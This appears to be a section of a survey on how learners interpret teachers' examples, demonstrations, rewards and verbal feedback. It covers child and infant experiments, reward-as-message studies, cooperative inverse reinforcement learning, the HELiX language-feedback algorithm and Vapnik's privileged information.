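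The coincidence is informative only if the person choosing the examples knows what the word means. Xu and Tenenbaum tested this in a second 2007 paper. Participants saw one object with its new name. Then either the experimenter pointed out two more examples, or the participants picked two themselves and were told they were right. Both groups ended up with three examples of the same narrow kind, but the participants with a teacher more often restricted the word to that kind. Among adults the effect was very large (a Cohen's d of 1.49, where 0.5 counts as medium), but with only 14 of them it was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 2.97. Among 24 children it was 1.21.

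Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the experiment five times with adults, four times online and once in person:

| Experiment | Adults analysed | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| 1, online | 195 | 0.17 |
| 2, online, with a picture of the teacher | 90 | 0.33 |
| 3, in person | 31 | 0.45 |
| 4, online, with objects closer to the originals | 140 | 0.59 |
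| 5, exact repeat of 4 | 347 | 0.71 |

All five effects went in the predicted direction, but only the last two were statistically significant. Combined with the original results, they give an effect of 0.53, about a third of the first estimate for adults. Lewis and Frank warn against concluding from the table that the choice of objects matters, since experiments 4 and 5 were identical and also gave different results. The best reading is that people do take account of who chose the examples, but less than the original experiments suggested.

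Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) challenged the Bayesian explanation of the coincidence effect. In their experiments, people restricted a new word to the narrow kind only when they saw all the examples at the same time. When the examples came one after another, the effect disappeared, even with six of them. The probability of drawing three Dalmatians is the same either way, so the Bayesian account doesn't explain the difference. Spencer and colleagues attribute the effect to attention, memory and visual comparison. This is a serious objection to the Bayesian account, but these processes don't easily explain the effect of a teacher, because both groups in Lewis and Frank's experiments ended up looking at the same kind of display, with three examples marked.

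Much of what children do with new words fits both kinds of explanation. A child who sees a ball and an unfamiliar gadget and hears "fep" usually picks the gadget. The child may be reasoning that the speaker would have said "ball" for the ball, or may simply expect each thing to have one name. Lewis and Frank add that nearly every psychology experiment has this ambiguity, because participants know that an experimenter chose what they see.

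Children can also take the learner's point of view when they teach. In an experiment that Shafto and colleagues describe, six-year-olds had to teach someone a fact about all dogs. They chose a golden retriever, a Dalmatian and a collie as examples more often than three Dalmatians.

### Infants and the source of the evidence

Before they can talk much, children are sensitive to how somebody selects examples. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010), infants of about 15 months watched an adult take three blue balls from a transparent box and squeeze each one to make it squeak. The adult then gave the infant a yellow ball that made no sound. The box held 12 blue balls and 4 yellow ones for half of the 30 infants, and 4 blue and 12 yellow for the other half. When most of the balls were blue, 80% of the infants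 squeezed the yellow ball, compared with 33% when most were yellow.

The adult's actions were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the contents of the box. Three blue balls from a mostly blue box could easily be a random selection, in which case yellow balls may well squeak too. Three blue balls from a mostly yellow box suggest that the adult was picking out the ones that squeak.

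In the researchers' model, the infant considers random and deliberate selection equally likely. If all the balls squeak, three blue ones in a row have a probability of (1/4)³ = 1/64 in the mostly yellow box, however the adult selects them. If only blue balls squeak, the probability is 1 for an adult who picks squeaky balls and 1/64 for one who picks at random, an average of about 0.51. The evidence favours "only blue balls squeak" by about 33 to 1. In the mostly blue box, the ratio is less than 2 to 1.

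A simpler explanation is that infants extend a property from the common colour to the rare one but not the reverse. To exclude this, Gweon and colleagues designed another experiment in which the adult took only one blue ball from the mostly yellow box. The model then favours "only blue balls squeak" by just 2.5 to 1. They report that across five experiments, including some in which the adult visibly picked at random or on purpose, infants adjusted their expectations to how the adult chose the balls.

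The model considers only three possibilities: that the blue balls squeak, that the yellow ones do, or that all of them do. Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz acknowledge that there are others, such as that the three squeezed balls and one more squeak. *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)* (Davis and Marcus, 2014) discusses this choice. The experiment also provides little evidence about teaching itself, because an infant only has to recognise that the adult is picking squeaky balls, which the adult might do for fun.

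The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely make a stronger claim, known as natural pedagogy. They propose that humans have a natural ability to teach and to recognise teaching, and that infants take signals such as eye contact and the sound of their own name to mean that something generally useful will follow. Csibra has argued that this ability explains why knowledge accumulates over generations in humans but not in other animals.

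The best-known evidence comes from a hiding game for 10-month-olds, which Shafto and colleagues describe. An adult repeatedly hides a toy in container A and lets the infant find it, then hides it in container B while the infant watches. Infants tend to keep searching in A. In 2008, József Topál, with Csibra, Gergely and others, found that infants made this mistake much less often when the adult did not call their name or look back and forth between them and the container. They interpreted this to mean that infants who received these signals had learned a general lesson, that toys belong in A.

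Critics dispute this interpretation because the signals also affect attention. An infant looking at a friendly face may form a weaker memory of where the toy went last and fall back on the habit of reaching for A. That infant would make the same mistake without thinking it was being taught, so the search errors alone can't show which explanation is right.

Natural pedagogy also differs from the model of a helpful teacher, which changes only the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Csibra and Gergely say that the learner expects a lesson about a general kind of thing, and this expectation changes the prior. Both could be true, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

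### What a demonstration rules out

If learners assume that a teacher has shown them what matters, they should also draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested this in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2011), using preschool children and a toy with several functions. Some children saw a knowledgeable adult demonstrate one function. Others saw the same function triggered by accident or by somebody who didn't know the toy. The children with the knowledgeable teacher then explored the toy less and discovered fewer of its other functions.

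Their behaviour follows from the model. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that a toy has one function or two, and that a teacher who knew of two would show both of them four times out of five. When the teacher shows only one, the probability that there is only one becomes

1 / (1 + 1/5) = 5/6

An accident would reveal a single function whether or not the toy had another, so the probability that it has another stays at 1/2. A child who was taught the function has less reason to keep looking for others than a child who saw the accident.

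Bonawitz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which instruction speeds up learning of the thing taught but narrows the possibilities the child considers. This effect is easy to miss in arguments about direct instruction and discovery learning, which usually treat teaching as a supply of good examples. Narrowing the possibilities saves the child time if the teacher has shown everything, but it does harm when the teacher has left something out, through ignorance or to keep the lesson short, and the child has no way of knowing. If the child knew that this teacher always showed one function at a time, the demonstration would leave the probability at 1/2, as the accident did.

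## How should a learner interpret a teacher's demonstrations and rewards?

Besides labelling examples, teachers show a learner how to do a task and reward or punish what the learner does. The standard approach in machine learning treats a demonstration as behaviour to copy and a reward as a quantity to maximise, but people who are trying to teach often don't intend either to be interpreted that way.

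### The standard interpretations

Suppose a person guides a robot arm through a task. Let x be a situation the arm was in, u the movement the person chose there, and π_θ(x) the movement the robot would choose with weights θ. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, minimises

L(θ) = Σ ‖u − π_θ(x)‖²

where the sum runs over the demonstrated situations. Losey, in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, gives this as the basic example of a loss for learning from people. It is the squared loss of ordinary supervised learning, with the demonstrator as supervisor.

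A copied movement may be useless when the task changes, so other methods are designed to infer the purpose behind the behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner searches for a reward function (a rule that gives points to situations or actions) under which the demonstrated behaviour would score well. A robot that watches somebody walk around a puddle might infer that walking through puddles loses points, and then avoid them on other routes. The method normally assumes that the demonstrator does the task as efficiently as possible, apart from random slips.

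Rewards from a teacher usually go into ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner tries actions, receives a reward r after each one, and looks for the behaviour with the largest total

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third of its value.

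### Showing and doing

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) distinguish performing a task from teaching it. In their example, a cook washes their hands after touching raw chicken, and when teaching a beginner, also makes sure the beginner sees it. The paper models the teacher with the rule that Shafto and colleagues proposed for labelled examples, replacing examples with demonstrations and concepts with reward functions.

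In their first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three marked locations. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right location, and others for how well a partner would do after watching them. One location could be reached by two equally long routes, up and then right or right and then up, but a person who started by going right might be heading somewhere else. For the two locations where the model predicted a difference, people whose bonus depended on a partner took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the others. They did so even though arriving at the location would have revealed it anyway.

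In the second experiment, the grid contained orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe, but an observer would not. Participants who were doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while those who were showing it made detours through the safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth where two of them met. Those showing the task returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those doing it. The detours carried no penalty, and the two groups won about the same number of points.

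A robot that copied these paths would learn to walk in circles. Inverse reinforcement learning works much better, even with an existing algorithm that assumes ordinary, efficient behaviour. When Ho and colleagues gave the paths to such an algorithm, it recovered the true rewards more accurately from people showing the task than from people just doing it. A literal learner can therefore benefit from a helpful demonstration even if it doesn't account for the demonstrator's intent to teach.

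### How praise can create a loop

Suppose an owner wants a dog to walk home along a path, from A through B, C and D, without stepping on the flowers:

| C | D | House |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | flowers | flowers |
| **A** | flowers | flowers |

The owner gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one. Stepping from the flowers back onto the path counts as correct. A dog that walks straight home earns 4 points.

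At D, the dog is one step from the house. Going in earns 1 point and ends the walk. The dog can instead step down into the flowers (−1), left to B (+1), up to C (+1) and right to D (+1). It is then back at D with 2 extra points and can still go in or repeat the detour, so a dog that cares equally about all future rewards will never go home.

With discounting, one detour followed by going home beats going straight home if

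−1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ > 1

which is true when γ is above about 0.74. A dog with a lower discount factor goes home. With a higher one, it takes the detour, faces the same choice when it returns to D, and takes the detour again. The owner could prevent this by taking away more than 3 points for stepping into the flowers, or by rewarding only the final step into the house.

The problem doesn't arise if the dog treats +1 as a message that the last step was correct. Such a learner considers every plan π the teacher might have in mind, where a plan specifies a step for each tile, and applies Bayes' rule:

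P(π | feedback) ∝ P(π) · Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π)

The product has one factor for each time the learner took step aᵢ from tile sᵢ and received feedback fᵢ. More praise for the step from C to D makes the learner more certain that the step is right, but gives the learner no reason to go back and repeat it.

### Rewards as messages

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used this kind of garden to find out which learner people have in mind. In one experiment, 39 people watched 24 simulated dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from an electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. They also judged whether a dog would welcome certain combinations, such as two scoldings followed by three praises. By their own judgements, 36 of the 39 had given rewards that created a loop a dog would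 find worthwhile. One group of 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn praise just by walking back and forth.

Teachers might give generous praise at first and withdraw it once the dog has learned. In a later experiment, 41 people trained a single dog whose behaviour the researchers had programmed to improve. After the dog had behaved perfectly for seven days, people had reduced their rewards, and the one loop the researchers tested no longer earned a total clearly above zero. This is closer to what a teacher using incentives should do, but people were still rewarding correct steps along the path, which incentives alone would not require.

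The strongest evidence comes from three experiments, each with 180 people, in which the simulated learners learned from the feedback. Some treated it as a message and others as a reward to maximise. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but the reward maximisers often circled there instead of going into the house. Their teachers could see this and did not reduce the praise for steps along the way. In general, the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the worse it learned the task. The results were similar when the learner was a simulated four-year-old on the way to the bathroom. A simulated teacher who gave a large reward only for entering the house succeeded with every type of learner, so the task itself was teachable.

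Another possible explanation for these results is that people imagine a learner who wants rewards but doesn't look ahead. Such a dog, with a discount factor of 0, would never exploit the loop at D. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested a range of discount factors with 749 people. The dog started next to its door, and the teacher had to get it to walk towards the door from each of four tiles in a row. The teacher first had to drive the dog away from the door and then reverse the lesson. An ideal teacher needs 11 steps on average, whatever the discount factor. People had up to 40 steps and could see the dog's current preferences on a "brain scanner". Some could also preview how each possible reward would change those preferences.

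| How the simulated dog used rewards | Trained successfully, with preview | Without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Maximised them, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% |
| Maximised them, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
| Maximised them, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% |
| Maximised them, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% |
| As messages, adding up all feedback | 30% | 33% |
| As messages, averaging all feedback | 27% | 26% |

People did best with dogs that looked only one step ahead. They did worse with dogs that treated rewards as messages, which seems to conflict with the 2019 results. The difference may come from how the dogs weighted old feedback. Those that treated rewards as messages gave old feedback as much weight as new, so a teacher who had praised three steps away from the door had to cancel out all three. The reward-maximising dogs replaced 90% of their old estimate with each new reward. Chuang and colleagues also prove that the first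 kind of dog, which averages its feedback, is a reward maximiser with γ = 0 whose updates shrink over time. For a designer, whether the learner treats rewards as messages or maximises them matters less than whether it treats each reward as a judgement of its latest step and can quickly revise what it has learned.

People also interpret punishment as a message when they receive it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if both communicate the same thing.

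### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) includes the teacher's intention in the learning problem. It begins with two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that sees a person look for coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have some. Second, making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is a poor way to teach it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare supplies are and let the robot try.

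Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot, with these elements:

- a set of states of the world, and a rule for how the next state depends on the current one and on both players' actions;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the two actions and the human's preferences θ;
- a probability distribution over starting states and preferences, which both players know;
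- a discount factor γ.

Only the human knows θ. Both players receive the same reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the rules don't require either.

In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At first the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

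Suppose θ is 0.49. The human's best performance is to make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that assumes it is watching the best performance infers that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the demonstration is worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

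For any θ below 0.5, making one of each is better if

1 + 50 > 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ)

which means that θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the same demonstration is best up to 51/92, or about 0.554. A robot that knows this will take "one of each" to mean that the two items are worth roughly the same, and will still make 50 of each. Neither player can then do better by changing strategy alone.

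The robot in this game still maximises the human's expected reward, averaging over the preferences the human might have. The main difference from the standard model is that the human chooses the data knowing how the robot will interpret them.

In a simulation with no human participants, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a robot learn to navigate a map from one demonstration. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robot behaved better after an instructive demonstration that visited each good area than after an expert demonstration that went straight to the best area and stayed there.

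The full game is hard to solve, because each player's best action depends on what the other will infer. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. In their solutions to larger problems, the human player teaches, the robot interprets the behaviour as teaching, and the human gets more reward. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) argues from similar results that robots could take part in the kind of teaching people already do with one another. All of this assumes that the human plays the expected part, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow a coordinated strategy.

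### When the person is simply acting

The main objection is that a robot may see a lesson where there isn't one. Milli and Dragan illustrate this with a robot that has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who is just going somewhere takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. If it isn't, both take the pavement.

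Suppose the robot starts with equal belief in the two possibilities and sees a person take the pavement. A literal robot gives the grass being allowed a probability of

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3

A pedagogical robot gives this possibility a probability of 0, because a teacher would have used the grass. If the person was just going somewhere and not teaching, the robot is certain of a conclusion that is wrong one time in three. A literal robot watching a real teacher makes a milder mistake, because it is less sure than it could be but its belief has moved in the right direction.

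Their theorem that taking a teacher literally is never the worse of these two mistakes also applies to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, because the players share a reward. To test it on people, Milli and Dragan used the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment and measured how often each robot identified the right reward function. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogical robot was significantly less accurate with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were showing how to do it.

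Surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogical robot with people who were showing the task, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogical robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem is that real teachers differ from the model.

Part of that difference arises because some people asked to teach don't do much teaching. The model of a helpful teacher was the better fit for only 70% of the people demonstrating the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogical robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogical robot would still have beaten the literal one at 90%, so people must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

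### Estimating the kind of teacher

One reply is that the robot shouldn't assume either kind of person. If it believed that 70% of people were teaching, the probability of seeing somebody on the pavement when walking on the grass is allowed would be 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15. After seeing this, the robot would put the probability that the grass is allowed at 0.15/1.15, or about 13%, so it would lean towards "not allowed" without becoming certain.

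This works in the example because the robot knows how both kinds of people behave. With Milli and Dragan's real demonstrations, neither a mixture of the two models nor an estimate of how much each individual was teaching made the robot more accurate. These results come from one small task, so they don't rule out a better model of teachers, but they suggest that a robot needs to know more about its teacher than a single number for helpfulness.

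### Training people to teach robots

Milli and Dragan suggest helping the human teacher instead, perhaps by building simpler robots that are easier to teach. People can also learn to teach a particular machine, as Cakmak and Thomaz found when they gave participants step-by-step instructions for teaching a robot about cartoon faces.

Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, tried this with rewards. Twenty novices taught a robot arm to reach a point by rating eight movements, the fewest that can teach this learner, because it has eight unknown quantities to estimate. Half then practised with an on-screen bar that showed the ideal rating, and half practised without it. In the group with the bar, the error in the ratings fell by 83% and the error in the arm's path by 89%. The other group didn't improve significantly.

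Some of the ideal ratings are the opposite of what a teacher would naturally give. During practice, one large movement took the arm all the way to the target, but its correct rating was −100, the lowest possible, because the reward formula subtracts points for large movements, which could damage the robot. A person who uses rewards as messages would have praised that movement. The training therefore taught people to supply the quantity that a reward maximiser needs.

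It is less clear whether the skill transfers. On a second task, reaching a line, the guided group's rating error fell by 64% without further guidance. The arm's error fell by 70%, but with ten people in the group, this drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

Sun and colleagues also trained ten people to demonstrate the movements directly, and a robot learned to copy the demonstrations. Copying gave more accurate paths over short periods, up to about 2.8 seconds on the first task and 0.7 seconds on the second, while rewards gave better results over longer periods. Small errors in copying can carry a robot into situations that the teacher never demonstrated. Losey's group addresses this problem by designing losses that keep the robot close to the demonstrations.

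Losey describes learning from human teachers as unsolved after more than 30 years of research. His group treats demonstrations, corrections, rankings and sketches as choices, and compares each with the alternatives the person could have chosen. This approach can combine several kinds of teaching, but the robot still needs information about which alternatives the person considered and why they rejected them.

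He also wants robots to show their teachers what they have learned and where they are unsure, so that people can concentrate on the gaps. The dog-training results suggest that this information is not enough by itself, since every teacher could see the dog's preferences and most dogs still failed to learn the task. Being able to preview a reward's effect saved successful teachers a step or two on average but did not detectably raise the success rate. In the grass example, a person who could tell the robot "the grass is fine" would settle the question whichever way they walked.

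## How much more can a teacher convey in words?

A teacher can reject a five-step solution by saying "that's wrong" or by saying "your second step is wrong". If each step has ten options, there are 100,000 possible solutions. The first comment rules out one of them, while the second rules out 10,000, because it applies to every solution with the same second step. More specific comments like the second can save a learner a lot of trial and error, if the teacher is right and the learner understands.

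### Learning from comments alone

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues model a learner that acts repeatedly and tries to earn as much reward as it can. Each action earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner gets a comment instead of seeing the reward. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each describing the situation (for example, "this user likes recent fantasy films"), and discards those that the comments contradict.

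The model rests on three assumptions:

1. The true hypothesis is in the set, and the learner can work out how much reward any action would earn under any hypothesis.
2. The learner can check a comment against a hypothesis. The check gives a loss ℓ(a, c, h) between 0 and 1, which is 0 if hypothesis h is consistent with comment c on action a.
3. The comments are unbiased. Averaged over the comments the teacher might make, no hypothesis has a lower loss than the true one.

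For example, a learner bets on a coin whose probability of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and hears only "match" or "miss". If it bets on heads and hears "match", heads must be possible, so the hypothesis 0 gets a loss of 1 and the other two get a loss of 0. A fuller comment, such as "the coin seems to favour tails", would also count against 0.5.

The learning algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis whose average loss so far is close to the lowest. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it picks the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward and takes the best action under that hypothesis. This either earns the reward or produces a comment that may rule the hypothesis out. In the coin game, tails is at least as good a bet as heads under all three hypotheses, so HELiX would bet on tails without finding out which hypothesis is true.

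The model therefore still contains an expected loss, and by the third assumption the true hypothesis minimises it. But this loss measures how poorly a hypothesis fits the teacher's comments, not its errors on future cases, and the average is over comments on actions the learner chose. HELiX keeps all the hypotheses near the minimum, rather than a single minimiser, and uses the differences between them to decide what to try next. Xu, Nie and colleagues conjecture that a learner that acted on any one hypothesis that fitted the comments would have no general guarantee, because it might never try the action that would expose its mistake.

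### Measuring what comments reveal

A teacher who only said "hmm" could satisfy all three assumptions, since "hmm" contradicts nothing, but the learner would learn nothing about the rewards. The theory therefore needs a measure of how much the comments reveal about the rewards, and Xu, Nie and colleagues call theirs the transfer eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest series of actions in which each new action could still surprise the learner, because two hypotheses that the comments on all earlier actions cannot distinguish predict different rewards for it.

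The exact definition starts with a tolerance ε. An action a depends on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses h and h′ that satisfies

Σᵢ (E[ℓ(aᵢ, C, h)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ)) ≤ ε²

also satisfies

|r_h(a) − r_h′(a)| ≤ ε

Here C is a random comment that the teacher might make on aᵢ if h′ were true, ℓ_min(aᵢ) is the lowest expected loss that any hypothesis has on such comments, and r_h(a) is the reward for a under h. The first condition means that h would fit the comments almost as well as possible even if h′ were true. The second means that h and h′ predict nearly the same reward for a. The transfer eluder dimension at ε is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some tolerance of ε or more, no action depends on the ones before it.

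Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the original eluder dimension in 2013 for learners who see their rewards. Both conditions in its definition use differences in reward.

### A hidden chain of steps

In the main example, the learner has to find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, with |S| options for each. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The table gives the order of the dimension for four kinds of comment.

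| What the teacher says | Order of the dimension | With 5 steps and 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is right | \|S\|^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | \|S\| · L | 50 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | L | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

The figures in the last column are correct up to constant factors, but they are easy to check by counting attempts. With right-or-wrong feedback, each failure rules out only the chain just tried, so the learner may have to try nearly all 100,000.

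A learner who hears which step is wrong can cross off one option at that step. With nine wrong options at each of five steps, it makes at most 45 wrong attempts, and 22.5 on average if it guesses at random among the remaining options. These figures are the same whether the teacher names the first wrong step or any other. If the teacher also gives the correction, each wrong attempt fixes one step for good, so the learner makes at most five wrong attempts.

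Comments that don't give a correction can be just as powerful. Suppose the target is a string of 20 zeros and ones. If the teacher says only whether each attempt is right or wrong, the learner may need about a million attempts. If the teacher says which digits are wrong, the learner can work out the target after one attempt by flipping those digits.

By this measure, the best thing a teacher can do is tell the learner the answer. Most teachers would dispute that, but the result follows because the learner in the example faces the same problem in every round and never needs to solve another. The model also extends to problems that change from round to round, where a worked solution helps with later problems only if it rules out hypotheses that would also give wrong answers to those.

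Xu, Nie and colleagues also prove that comments are never worse than rewards by this measure if, whenever two hypotheses predict different rewards for an action, comments on that action separate the hypotheses to a similar degree. The dimension they define is then no larger than the original one for a learner who sees rewards, up to a rescaling of the loss.

A problem with a large dimension can still be easy. If the teacher names only the best action, the dimension can be infinite, because the other actions' rewards could be anything. HELiX still solves the problem in one step, because the same action is best under all the remaining hypotheses. In the hidden chain, the full solution gives a finite dimension only because every other chain is known to earn 0.

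### Guarantees and tests

Regret is the total reward that a learner misses by not taking the best action from the start. Over T rounds, HELiX's regret is at most of order

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the check can tell apart. (The formula leaves out some logarithmic factors.) The regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss of reward per round shrinks towards zero. It does so slowly: halving the bound on that average takes 16 times as many rounds. When the learner can compute a score from each comment, the average score equals the reward, and the check is a squared loss, the bound improves to order √(T · d · log N). Halving the average then takes four times as many rounds, the usual rate for learners who see rewards.

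The researchers tested a version of HELiX on two games, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. In Battleship, the model had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships. After each shot, it received the updated map and was told whether it had hit a ship. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares. Each uncovered square showed how many mines were next to it. The researchers kept score in both games but did not show the score to the model.

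For each move, the model wrote three hypotheses and the best action under each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. If one action scored highest under all three, HELiX played it. Otherwise, it played the action with the highest single score. This earned more reward in both games than having the model write one hypothesis and act on it, and the margin was large in Minesweeper.

HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the simpler method, so some of the gain could come from extra computation. But extra computation can't explain all of it, because a variant that did not check for agreement among the hypotheses used even more tokens and did worse than HELiX. The tests are weaker evidence about teaching, because a game program produced all the feedback, and "hit" or "miss" is very different from an explanation by somebody who has noticed what the learner misunderstood.

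### When comments are wrong or misunderstood

The guarantee holds when the teacher's mistakes are random, but not when they are consistent. Suppose the second step of the chain is either A or B, the truth is A, and the teacher's comments on that step are wrong one time in ten. A learner who discarded a hypothesis at the first contradiction would have a 65% chance of discarding A within ten comments. If the learner averages its losses instead, A's average loss settles at about 0.1 and B's at about 0.9, so it keeps A. But if the teacher believes the answer is B, the averages are reversed and the learner becomes confident in B.

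A misunderstanding has the same effect as a wrong comment, because the loss depends only on how the learner reads the words. If these errors raise the true hypothesis's average loss above the minimum by at most Δ, the regret bound gains a term of order √Δ in every round. Because of the square root, even small errors matter. A Δ of 0.01 can add on the order of 0.1 per round, and this amount doesn't shrink with more rounds. Errors in working out rewards from a hypothesis matter less, because an error of up to δ adds an amount proportional to δ per round.

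The researchers checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates at 96% of the steps. The game never gave false feedback, so this tests how well the model interpreted the comments and generated hypotheses, but not how it would perform with an unreliable teacher.

The learner in this theory also takes comments literally and has no model of why the teacher made one comment and not another. Xu, Nie and colleagues deliberately leave this out because they think it is hard to model accurately how people choose their words. A pupil who hears "check your second step" may infer that the teacher thinks the rest is fine. HELiX would infer this only if the inference were already built into the check.

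### Commentary that is available only in training

The pathologist's report on a biopsy image, which the learner has only in training, is an example of what Vapnik calls privileged information.

His method for using it builds on the support vector machine, a maximum-margin learner. When no boundary separates the classes cleanly, each training example gets a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which it falls short of the margin. The machine minimises

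‖w‖² + C · (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

where w determines the boundary, a small ‖w‖ means a wide margin, and C sets the price of falling short. With 1,000 images, it has to estimate 1,000 slacks. The modified method, SVM+, calculates each slack from the teacher's commentary xᵢ* instead:

ξᵢ = w* · xᵢ* + b*

If the commentary consists of 20 numbers per image, SVM+ estimates 21 quantities instead of 1,000. For example, it might learn that images whose reports mention "abnormal cells of unclear origin" tend to have large slacks, and so avoid bending the boundary to fit them.

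The earlier comparison of 320 examples with 100,000 applies to an imaginary teacher who supplies the exact slacks. For a real teacher, Vapnik and Izmailov give a bound with an extra term that depends on how quickly the learner can work out the slacks from the commentary. In standard situations, this term shrinks only at the slow rate of learning without a teacher. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a good teacher can choose commentary that makes it shrink faster.

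Natalia Pavlovich, a professor of Russian poetry, wrote short poems about 100 handwritten 5s and 8s and graded each digit on 21 qualities taken from the poems, such as aggressiveness and stability. The computer received her grades, not the poems. Nautilus' *Teaching Me Softly* presents a theoretical comparison as an experimental finding when it reports that, with her help, a process that might have needed 100,000 samples might need only 300. Vapnik derives these figures from the theory in *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher*. The fast method needs about the square root of the number of examples that the standard one needs, and the square root of 100,000 is about 316.

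Vapnik reports measured gains from privileged information in classifying proteins. The task was to tell two families of proteins apart by their amino-acid sequences, with the proteins' three-dimensional structures as the privileged information. In 77 such comparisons, SVM+ cut the error rate by a factor of at least 1.6 in 39 and made no difference in 11. In one of the best cases, the error fell from 43.3% to 6.7% with the same training examples. These experiments used structures rather than words, but they show that information available only in training can help a great deal, and that the benefit varies widely between tasks.

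Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM*, proved that an ordinary support vector machine can reproduce any SVM+ solution if each training example has the right weight. So a teacher's commentary, however rich, can change the boundary only in ways that weighting the examples also could. Weights can also produce some solutions that SVM+ can't reach with any commentary. When Lapin and colleagues chose the weights using a large set of extra labelled examples, the weighted machine did better than SVM+. A teacher's commentary may still be the easiest way to find good weights, since those extra examples would often be hard to get.

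In Vapnik and Izmailov's second method, which doesn't work through the slacks, the learner first finds a rule that predicts the diagnosis from the pathologist's reports. This should be easier than predicting it from pixels because the reports use a specialised language suited to the disease. The learner then uses the images to learn to estimate the most useful elements of the reports. For a new image, it estimates these elements and applies the rule to them. The teacher's vocabulary gives the learner new features, which weights on the examples can't do.

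### Pointing out a feature

A teacher can also correct a mistake by naming the feature that the learner overlooked. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) credits Dasgupta and colleagues with formalising this idea in 2018. The learner supports each prediction with an earlier example: "This is a fish, like that trout." If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and a feature that separates the two cases: "No, it's a mammal. It has a blowhole."

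In this setting, the cases fall into m groups, each with a single label. The feature the teacher names must hold for everything in the new animal's group and for nothing in the trout's. The learner can therefore add "no blowhole" to its rule for the trout's group, which excludes all whales and dolphins at once. If the new animal's group has no rule yet, the learner starts one with "has a blowhole". Each rule needs at most m − 1 conditions to exclude all the other groups. Every mistake after the first adds a condition to some rule, so the learner makes at most about m² mistakes.

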